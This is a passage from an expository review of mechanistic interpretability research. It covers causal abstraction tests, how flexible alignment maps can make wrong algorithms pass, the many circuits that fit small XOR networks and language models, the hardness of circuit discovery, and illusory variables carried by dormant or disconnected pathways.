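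The same trick works for a rival algorithm that stores V = same(a, b) and outputs V. With base (0, 1) and source (0, 0), this algorithm outputs "yes". We let (1, 2) stand for (1, 0.5) instead of (−1, 0.5), adjust the other entries, and get 100% again without changing the network. As with the labels on Putnam's rock, whoever writes the entries has already worked out the right answers, although these entries also give the right answers under interventions.

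The general proof builds such a map layer by layer. It requires that the possible inputs can be listed, so that the mixed combinations can be listed too and are therefore countable. Networks are continuous, so if one setting of a layer produces a clear "no", every setting close enough to it does too. There are uncountably many of these settings, so an unused one is always available. The proof also keeps a copy of everything the algorithm has computed so far in the layer's spare coordinate, so that later layers can use it. This requires that later layers not merge the newly chosen settings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes this requirement as a roughly one-to-one relation between layers.

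### What flexible maps found in practice

Even if a map exists, gradient descent may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and scored them on interventions not used in training. The simplest assigned whole units to variables. The second was linear, as in DAS. The third was a RevNet, an exactly invertible neural network, which they made more flexible by adding or widening layers.

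On the same/different task, linear maps could locate the two comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, as earlier work with DAS had found. RevNets reached close to perfect IIA in all three layers. The most flexible RevNets also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

The one exception was an algorithm that stores the first object and computes everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although by the theorem a suitable map should exist if the assumptions hold. A RevNet could fit over 99% of 1,000 training interventions, but with 1,280,000 it never exceeded 55%, even on the training set. Sutter and colleagues think the RevNet was too small for such a complicated function. This is plausible given the tiny distances in the third layer, since the map would have to separate inputs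 that the network had placed very close together.

The second task was indirect object identification. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then continues "Kristi gave it to", and the model should predict "Juana". The algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. Sutter and colleagues used four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and intervened in the middle layer.

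RevNets aligned the algorithm perfectly with models of all four sizes before training. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task. Their alignment scores were lower after training than before, possibly because the activations of small models come to point in similar directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract.

The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A RevNet with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect scores only as training went on. Linear maps scored well only near the end, and their scores followed the model's accuracy much more closely.

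A model that fails the task can still get a perfect score. Nearly all the test interventions combine two different sentences, so the model's usual wrong answers hardly affect the result. A random model's activations still contain enough information to identify each sentence, so a flexible map can learn the task in the model's place, by identifying the giver in the source and mapping it to activations that lead to the right name.

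Another experiment provides better evidence about trained networks, because the researchers knew which algorithm to expect. The network sees three pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. One algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, and requires both. The other checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, and requires at least one of these. Using interchange intervention training, Sutter and colleagues made one network store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another network store the second algorithm's variables.

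| Algorithm the network learned | IIA for that algorithm, linear map | IIA for its rival, linear map | IIA for both, RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle pair, and either outer pair | About 100% | About 65% | About 100% |
| First and middle, or middle and last | About 100% | About 75% | About 100% |

The test with linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks. The more flexible test, with RevNets, accepted both algorithms in each network, so it missed a difference that the researchers had built in.

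### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers who restrict the test to linear maps assume that the network stores its variables linearly. If they allow any map instead, nearly every algorithm passes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The third layer of the same/different network shows why this problem is hard to avoid. Linear maps fail to find the two comparisons in that layer. The network may no longer use them there, or it may still use them in a non-linear code. A RevNet does find them, but it probably would in either case, so neither result shows which is true.

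A high score with a linear map therefore supports the combined claim that the network runs the algorithm and stores the variables linearly. A low score may mean that either part of the claim is false, or that the search went badly. In one of five training runs of the largest Pythia model, even the flexible maps could not align the algorithm with the model, although it had learned to name the indirect object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they had not trained those maps well enough.

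They advise researchers to decide case by case and to use linear maps when they have reason to expect linear codes. They lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because linear scores closely match the model's accuracy, but they admit they cannot turn this intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these maps too may have learned part of the task.

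### The theorem as a recipe for control

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard see a positive side to the theorem, because its proof shows how to change a network so that it behaves as if someone had changed a variable in the algorithm. The changes are modular, meaning that we can alter one variable without altering the others. On a well-known philosophical account, a good causal explanation tells us how to manipulate a system in this way. They also compare the theorem to results in control theory that most people welcome, which show that any agent that performs well enough must contain a certain internal structure.

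They accept that the changes may be too complicated for anyone to carry out or even calculate. A simpler objection is that this kind of control over the network, though real and useful, is not a reason to prefer one algorithm to another. In the two-bit example, setting the activations to (−1, 0.5) does make the network output "no". But setting the first unit to any negative number would have done the same, and we don't need V for that. We used the algorithm only to choose which output to produce. With the rival algorithm, we would have had just as much control but chosen different outputs.

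### Names the map has not seen

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists for a given set of inputs. Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires complete knowledge of the network and of every possible intervention. Like a lookup table, this map has no entry for inputs that its builder did not consider. One natural response is to train the map on some inputs and test it on others.

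In the main experiment with names, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, using separate sets of names for training and testing. Even RevNets with eight and 16 layers now failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, RevNets still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

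This is the most useful of the replies, because the stricter test separates a model that can do the task from one that cannot. It also fits the explanation that the map, rather than the model, had been performing the computation. A map that has learned how a random model encodes "Juana" would not be expected to work for a new name, whereas a trained model may treat all names similarly.

It is less clear whether the stricter test can choose between two algorithms in a network that does solve the task. In the experiment with six objects, the test inputs were new random vectors, and the wrong algorithm still passed with RevNets. New vectors from the same range are an easier test than new names, so a bigger change in the inputs might have made the wrong algorithm fail. But the study used new names with only one algorithm.

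### Paying for a complicated map

Researchers had a similar debate about probes a few years earlier. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a variable, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds, the information is probably easy for the network to use too, but a powerful probe may succeed by memorising answers or computing them itself.

Most of the proposed solutions penalize complex probes in some way. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang compared a probe's accuracy with how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or measured how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations. A 2023 proposal was instead to train probes without labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of this settled the debate, because there was no agreed account of how networks represent information,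 so nobody could say how powerful a probe should be.

We can penalize alignment maps for complexity too, and the results for Pythia suggest that this is informative. The largest model needed a RevNet with several layers at the start of training but only one layer by the end. The model had changed in some way that made the variable easier to find, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not show. In the experiment with six objects, preferring simple maps would also have led us to the right algorithm both times.

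That second result is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the researchers had trained those networks to keep each variable in its own units. A network that learned the same algorithm without that constraint might encode the variables in a more complicated way, and a rival algorithm might then need the simpler map. The number of RevNet layers is also only one way to measure complexity. Preferring the simpler map doesn't help when two maps are equally simple, as with x + 1 and 2x in the toy network.

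### Re-descriptions that preserve a block

Restricting maps to linear ones is a rather blunt way to limit them, because a variable's meaning depends on whether a map mixes it with other variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out exactly how much mixing is harmless.

The proof starts with a network's coordinates already sorted into blocks, each of which holds one variable. A block may need several coordinates. For example, if a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, locating a day takes two coordinates, and two researchers may choose different axes for the same circle. Some methods can reliably find a block without determining which coordinates to use inside it, a property known as block identifiability.

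Zaghw and colleagues prove that a map preserves every constructive abstraction based on the original blocks if it re-describes each block separately and reversibly. The map may then also shuffle the coordinates, as long as we keep track of where each block went. Any map not of this form breaks at least one such abstraction.

Their example of a harmful map has two variables, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. In the old coordinates, we can set x₁ to 0 without reading x₂. In the new ones, the same intervention copies the current value of y₂ into y₁ instead of setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Reading x₁ also requires both new coordinates. The re-description that turned the circuit M* into the same/different algorithm has this form, with "same" in place of XOR.

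A map that stays within one block is harmless even if it is highly non-linear, while a simple rotation can break an abstraction if it mixes two blocks. Mixing blocks doesn't always break an abstraction, though. If a variable is x₁ XOR x₂, for example, XORing both x₁ and x₂ with the same bit from another block leaves the variable unchanged because the two changes cancel out.

In a small experiment showing how the result might be used, Zaghw and colleagues trained 11 autoencoders, networks that compress data and then reconstruct it, on artificial data with two known concepts. They chose one as a reference and kept the four others that reconstructed the data accurately enough. They changed a concept by editing its block in the reference network, then used fitted maps between matching blocks to transfer the edit to the other four. The errors after editing were at most 0.012 on a normalised scale,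 compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction without an edit.

The researchers used labelled examples to learn which block held which concept, and they gave the networks a structure that matched the data. The theorem likewise takes the blocks and the abstraction as given. It can protect an alignment that we already have reason to trust, but we need some other way to establish the first one. In the two-bit example, the lookup table created the block for V, so there was no earlier block whose meaning it could preserve.

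### Matching mechanisms as well as variables

Another way to strengthen the test is to require each step of the algorithm to match a particular piece of the network. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this mechanism-level abstraction. Ordinary constructive abstraction compares the results of interventions on the two models. The stronger version also takes each mechanism c in the algorithm and pairs it with a diagram of mechanisms in the network, π(c), such that

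c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c)

where τ again turns the network's values into the algorithm's. Translating before or after the step must now give the same value for every step separately.

The hand-built same/different network satisfies this on the values it can reach. The K units and the output unit together match the algorithm's last step.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) had proposed a similar condition a few months earlier. Lorenz and Tull show that, after a correction, it is a special case of theirs. Englberger and Dhami also describe which diagrams of causes can result from simplifying a more detailed one. We may merge variables. We may also delete a variable that feeds into at most one other, and connect its causes directly to its effect. Each K unit in the hand-built network feeds only into the output, so we can delete all four, merge H₁ with H₂ and H₃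 with H₄, and arrive at the diagram of the algorithm.

We cannot do this with M*. A single gate takes all four inputs and computes its answer, and merging and deleting cannot split that gate into two comparisons. This agrees with the intuition that M* does not really run the algorithm.

The condition excludes M* only if we have to use the circuit's own gates. If we may re-describe the circuit first, we get the algorithm itself, and its mechanisms match trivially. The lookup table for the two-bit network would apparently pass as well, because in the coordinates p and q, one part of the network computes p from the input and another computes the answer from p and q, exactly as in the algorithm. Matching mechanisms is therefore a stricter test for a fixed set of coordinates, but we still need to limit how we choose the coordinates. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often the abstractions that researchers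 use in practice would meet the condition.

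## How many different algorithms fit one small network

Even a very small network can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests perfectly, including when researchers fix the coordinates by taking the network's units as they are. Méloux and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by training networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation and counting the ones that worked.

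The question of identifiability comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible setting of its parameters. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if only one candidate meets the accepted standards of evidence.

### Two ways to search

In this approach, an explanation has to specify which algorithm the network runs and which parts of the network run it. Researchers can identify either one first.

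Méloux and colleagues call the first strategy "where-then-what". Researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, then work out what each unit in it does. They judge a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the whole network's. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

The second strategy, "what-then-where", starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units that could carry its variables. A mapping from variables to units is consistent if its IIA is 100%, and minimal if removing any unit would make it inconsistent.

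Several explanations can all be true if they differ only in how much detail they give, like the two versions of Euclid's method. Two explanations are incompatible if neither is a more detailed version of the other and they either give the network different intermediate steps or place the same step in different units.

### Two recipes for XOR

XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, is a good test case because it has several familiar recipes. Two of them are:

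- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Two recipes can compute the XOR of bits a and b, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The first checks that at least one bit is 1 and that they are not both 1. The second checks whether only a is 1 or only b is 1. Both give the same answer for every input, but they compute different intermediate values, so they can fail differently when one of those values is wrong. If a AND b were stuck at 0, the first recipe would wrongly give 1 for the input (1, 1). If b AND NOT a were stuck at 0, the second would wrongly give 0 for (0, 1).

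One network can contain both. Suppose it has four hidden units:

- P = max(0, a − b)
- Q = max(0, b − a)
- R = max(0, a + b)
- S = max(0, a + b − 1)

Its output is P + Q + R − 2S, and it answers "yes" if this is above 0.5.

| Input (a, b) | P | Q | R | S | Whole network | P and Q alone | R and S alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
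| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q form a perfect circuit that follows the second recipe. R and S form another that follows the first recipe, if we count any value of R above 0.5 as 1. The two circuits have no unit in common. If we set the units outside a subset to zero, six of the 16 possible subsets are perfect circuits, including the whole network.

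A single circuit can also have several interpretations. R takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it is an OR gate if values above 0.5 count as 1, and an AND gate if only values above 1.5 do. Either label works when all four units are present, because P and Q already determine the answer.

### What the full count found

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a trained XOR network. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a set of logic gates, making 45,543 in all. They also tried starting from algorithms, and with only two candidates they found 159 perfect minimal mappings between the algorithms and the network.

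So the network had several perfect circuits, and a typical circuit had many interpretations. More than one algorithm matched the network, and the same algorithm could match it in many places. The total of 45,543 interpretations probably overstates the number of different algorithms, since relabeling a unit that hardly matters produces a new interpretation. But the 159 mappings had no superfluous units, and they still averaged about 80 per algorithm.

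The median number of explanations rose from 38 in the narrowest networks to 910,000 in the widest when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping.

Training a network on more tasks reduced the count, presumably because the same units then had to satisfy more requirements, but did not reliably reduce it to one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to classify handwritten digits and found 3,209 valid circuits when they searched only its last layers.

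### Why the smallest circuit does not settle it

An obvious response is to prefer the smallest explanation. In the four-unit network this gives a tie, because each recipe needs two units.

"Smallest" is also ambiguous, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with another XOR example. Six units with the values b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b and 0 feed into a final XOR gate. The output is always b, because the two copies of a cancel, the two copies of a XOR b cancel, and 0 has no effect. The paper distinguishes four standards for a minimal circuit.

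| Standard | What it requires | A circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks the circuit | The first five units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one unit breaks it | b, a, a |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | a, a XOR b |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer units | b |

The circuit in the second row still works without either copy of a, but removing only one copy breaks it. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that the circuit needed every unit.

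The strictest standard selects the single unit that holds b. This is a good short summary of the network's function, but it omits the other five units, whose values also go into the final gate. The network reaches its answer partly through a series of cancellations. Gradient descent does not automatically remove such unnecessary computation, so the shortest working circuit may not best describe how the network computes.

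### From four inputs to a language model

An XOR network has only four possible inputs, so many circuits may match its answers more or less by luck. A language model has to handle vastly more inputs, which should rule out many candidate circuits, but it also has vastly more parts from which to build them. The small experiments showed both effects, since wider networks had more explanations and networks trained on more tasks had fewer. These experiments prove that the usual standards do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't measure how many explanations a typical behaviour of a language model has.

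Studies of language models suggest that circuits, at least, are rarely unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" they should predict D. The researchers chose tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

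The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but this may not mean that the models use different mechanisms for each. Connections found with one band of tokens also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core that most bands shared was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also worked across bands. Even repeated searches within one band produced different circuits, so Makou and colleagues concluded that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits.

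This result is reassuring about algorithms, though not about circuits. Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task that required two different rules, and their method detected the difference. So the lack of a difference between rare and common tokens is probably not a failure of the test. But they compared connections between whole components, so the models could still treat rare tokens differently at a finer level.

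*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts using the same tool would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and the task was to name the recipient in sentences such as "Kristi gave it to". Mahale combined published choices for the search method, the replacement activations, the measure of success and other settings into 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit.

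The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, compared with about 0.3% expected by chance for circuits of the median size. The circuits' functional agreement was close to chance, so Mahale rejects the idea that they were one mechanism in different forms. The most common conclusion, drawn from 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour depended mainly on early layers and many components. The next most common, drawn from 28%, was that it depended mainly on late layers and few components.

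Some of this disagreement may come from poor circuits. About a third had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and more than half had passed a test that rejected almost none. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale varied nearly everything about the method. Both results could be right if a language model has one main mechanism for a task and many defensible analyses capture only fragments of it. Mahale tested one model on one task, so it is too early to say how general the problem is.

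*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied the exhaustive approach to language models by limiting it to 12 neurons at a time. The questions had two steps. For example, to name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, a model must first identify the country as France. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question, which often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

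Across three models, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's confidence in its original answer was lower and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff between lower and higher confidence after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirming. Showing that different subsets can each change an answer is also weaker than showing that different circuits can each produce it. Still, someone who had found only one of these subsets might have concluded that its neurons were the ones responsible.

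How unique a circuit seems also depends on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but largely the same for different tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in how the model handles each example. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of one task, and proposes grouping the examples before looking for a circuit in each group. Two different circuits found for the same task can both be correct if each describes different examples.

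### The cost of searching

Méloux and colleagues could count every explanation because their networks were tiny. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, which form 2 to the power 32,491 subsets, so a full count would need a faster method than checking each one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that many versions of the circuit discovery problem have no efficient solution under standard assumptions in computer science. They studied multi-layer networks without attention, a type of network that transformers also contain.

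| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that gives the network's answer on one input | NP-complete |
| Find one that does so on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still |
| Count the circuits that work on one input | #P-complete |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Solvable in polynomial time |

Checking a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In the second row, even checking is hard, because a circuit that works on a million inputs may fail on the next. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

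The problem remains difficult even when the network is shallow, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find a circuit close to the smallest possible size. The third row is the most relevant to uniqueness, because showing that a circuit is the only one requires ruling out all the others.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find because only one of their units has to be necessary. The whole network gives the right answer, while a network with everything removed normally does not. If we remove the units one at a time in some order, the answer must change from right to wrong at some step. The circuit just before that step works, but stops working when the next unit is removed. We can find such a step by testing the halfway point, then the halfway point of the remaining stretch, and so on. For a network with 1,000 units, this takes about ten tests.

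Removing components in a different order may well produce a different circuit. Many automated methods work somewhat like this, removing one component at a time if the effect is small. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that such methods succeed because they solve this easier problem, which would also explain why the circuits they find contain unnecessary parts and vary with the methods' settings.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They are more hopeful about translating the one-input problems into logic puzzles for which good general-purpose solvers exist. That would help find a small circuit, but there could still be many others.

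### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, and several explanations may do that. Similarly, physicists can describe a falling ball by the forces on it, using Newtonian mechanics, or by its energies, using Lagrangian mechanics. Both give the same predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

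The comparison works for the labels x + 1 and 2x in the toy network with one intermediate unit, because they agree about every possible change to that unit. It does not work for the two recipes in the four-unit network. If P and Q were silenced, R and S would still produce the right answers, and the reverse is also true, so the network does not rely on either pair alone. It runs both recipes and adds the results. Both explanations are therefore wrong as they stand, and more experiments would resolve the disagreement.

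### Demanding more

The other response is to set stricter standards. Méloux and colleagues suggest this for anyone who thinks understanding requires a unique explanation, and they point to proposals for judging explanations by several criteria together.

Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to match the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. If f_G is the network, f_C the circuit and Z the region, the condition is

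‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the permitted difference. No amount of sampling can establish this. They instead join a copy of the circuit to the network, give both the same input, and use a program that can prove limits on a network's output. They tested the method on image classifiers, where circuits from ordinary sampling could fail after even minute changes to the input.

In the four-unit network, this condition rules out some candidates but does not select one. Suppose a circuit must give the same yes-or-no answer as the network whenever each input is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Both two-unit circuits pass this test. At (0.5, 0.5), the network and the R and S circuit answer "yes", while the P and Q circuit answers "no". At (0.4, 0), the network answers "yes" and both circuits answer "no". Both circuits would therefore fail if the test region were large enough to include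 (0.4, 0), which is the correct result because the network adds the two circuits together.

Researchers can also choose replacement activations more strictly. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly changed between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city.

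One could also train networks so that fewer explanations fit them, for example by adding the energy costs discussed in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* Over the four XOR inputs, the activations of P and Q add up to 2, and those of R and S to 5. A penalty on activity would therefore favour P and Q, and would make the network less likely to keep both pairs. This may help with future networks, but not with those already trained.

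### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If the standards accept too many algorithms, it may be easier to find out whether two networks run the same one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to do this without specifying the algorithm. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

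Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They find parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour on the task and alter them. The altered networks should still run the same algorithm. The method, which they call Congruity, then works as follows:

1. Make two variants of network 1 and two of network 2.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
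3. Check whether a variant of network 1 is closer to its sibling than to a variant of network 2. Then do the same starting from network 2. Each "yes" scores one point.
4. Repeat n times. If s is the total number of points, the result is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks run the same algorithm, a sibling should be closer about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so s is about n and the result is about 1. If a sibling is always closer, s is 2n and the result is 0.

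They tested the method on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and wrote six algorithms for this task. One sorts the list and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. On a shorter version of the task, [3, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3] and passes, while [1, 2, 2] fails because it has two even numbers in a row. Another algorithm replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats. It turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 0, 1], which has no repeats, and [1, 2, 2] into [0, 1, 1], which repeats 1.

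Sun and Toneva made 100 networks of varied sizes for each algorithm. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores, while those with different algorithms had low ones, averaging 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those four and the two counting algorithms. So the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related. The test was fairly favourable, though, because the researchers had trained the networks to keep the chosen algorithm's variables in place.

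They next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and that Pythia models of various sizes use another. Average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, against 0.13 between them. Some similarities across families, such as between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, were unexplained. But if the result holds up, researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply what they learn about this task to the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

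Sun and Toneva also used the method to compare how GPT-2 does two tasks, identifying parts of speech and predicting the next token. The score was 0.48 over all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, and no different from the overall score for articles and prepositions. This pattern fits their expectations, but the overall score is hard to interpret because nobody knows the right answer.

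Sun and Toneva also prove how far similar activations can be evidence of similar algorithms. Let d be the distance between two networks' activations, and e an allowance for differences in their outputs and for imperfect measurement. The distance between their interpretations is then at least

(d − e)/(L + 1)

where L measures how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the activations. A large difference in activations is therefore evidence of different algorithms. The reverse inference is weaker, because it depends on how much the implementations of each algorithm can vary. If researchers allow every alignment map, as in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, similar activations reveal very little.

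At best, the method lets an explanation of one network carry over to another. It does not identify an algorithm, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge, and it cannot choose between several explanations that fit the first network. It also depends on which parts count as unimportant. Sun and Toneva say it is enough to find parts that can each be removed on its own without changing the behaviour. In the four-unit XOR network, P, Q and R all meet this condition, but removing all three leaves a network that never answers "yes". Removing P and Q leaves one algorithm, and removing R and S leaves the other, so variants of a single network may not all run the same algorithm.

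## Variables that pass the test but play no part in the computation

An algorithm can pass interchange interventions even though the network never uses the variable they are meant to change. The copied activations change the output as the algorithm predicts, but through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally. This can happen even when researchers allow only rotations, so it is a different problem from the one in the theorem about unrestricted maps.

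### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers argued about such routes in 2023 and 2024, mostly over experiments on GPT-2 models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a small network that copies a number x to its output:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 2h₂ + h₃

The direction h₁ is called disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The direction h₂ is called dormant because changing it could change the output, but it is 0 for every input. It seems obvious that h₃ carries x.

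Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ changes the output to 5. Copying the coordinate along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, which depends on their sum, also changes the output to 5. The sum is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, and raising it by 4 along the diagonal adds 2 to each unit. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because this copy uses the difference in h₁, which the network ignores, to change h₂, which is the same for every input.

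Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in how GPT-2 small names the recipient in a sentence. Earlier work had found that some attention heads record whether the giver's name came first or second, and later heads use this record to pick the other name. A feed-forward layer between them seemed to play no part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the record in this layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

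| What they copied | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

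Copying the whole feed-forward layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, but copying one direction in it removed almost half of that preference on average. Most of this effect vanished when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, so they called the direction an illusion. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, so they accepted it as genuine.

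Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the same check rejects h₃ in the toy network. The output depends only on the hidden units' component along the line (0, 2, 1), so any direction splits into a part along this line and a part that doesn't affect the output. They calculated that copying only the part of h₃ along the line gives 1.8 instead of 5. The table adds the results for the diagonal, and for both directions when we rescale the part along the line to length 1.

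| Direction | Output when copied whole | Output from the part that is read | The same part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The check cannot separate the two directions in this network, because both lose most of their effect without rescaling and keep all of it with rescaling. The distinction itself also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose we describe h₁ and h₂ by their diagonal and the line perpendicular to it. The diagonal then contributes x to the output, the perpendicular contributes −x, and h₃ contributes x. We can say either that the diagonal and the perpendicular cancel and h₃ carries x, or that the perpendicular and h₃ cancel and the diagonal carries x.

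Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about the toy network, but reply that heads and feed-forward layers do different kinds of work in a real model, so researchers should not mix their coordinates freely. They also think it unlikely that every such idle layer contains strong contributions that happen to cancel.

Wu and colleagues also thought the experiments were weak. They read the 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, and pointed out that a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The second criticism is fair, since a direction trained on one pair only has to produce one known answer. The 4.2% is harder to dismiss, because several parts of a model may contribute to one signal. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers,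 and that direction cannot reflect anything the layer learned. The two sides did not disagree greatly, and Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

### A neuron that nothing reads

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can arise without a dormant or disconnected direction. The network only needs a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature, and a steering direction, along which a change alters the output. An alignment map can combine the two so that the feature seems to control the output. If the two directions are causally independent in the network's own computation, the result is a parasite feature.

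Their example is a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. We add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, and give it no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. The gender variable is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". The number variable is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and the model uses a plural verb whenever number is above 0.

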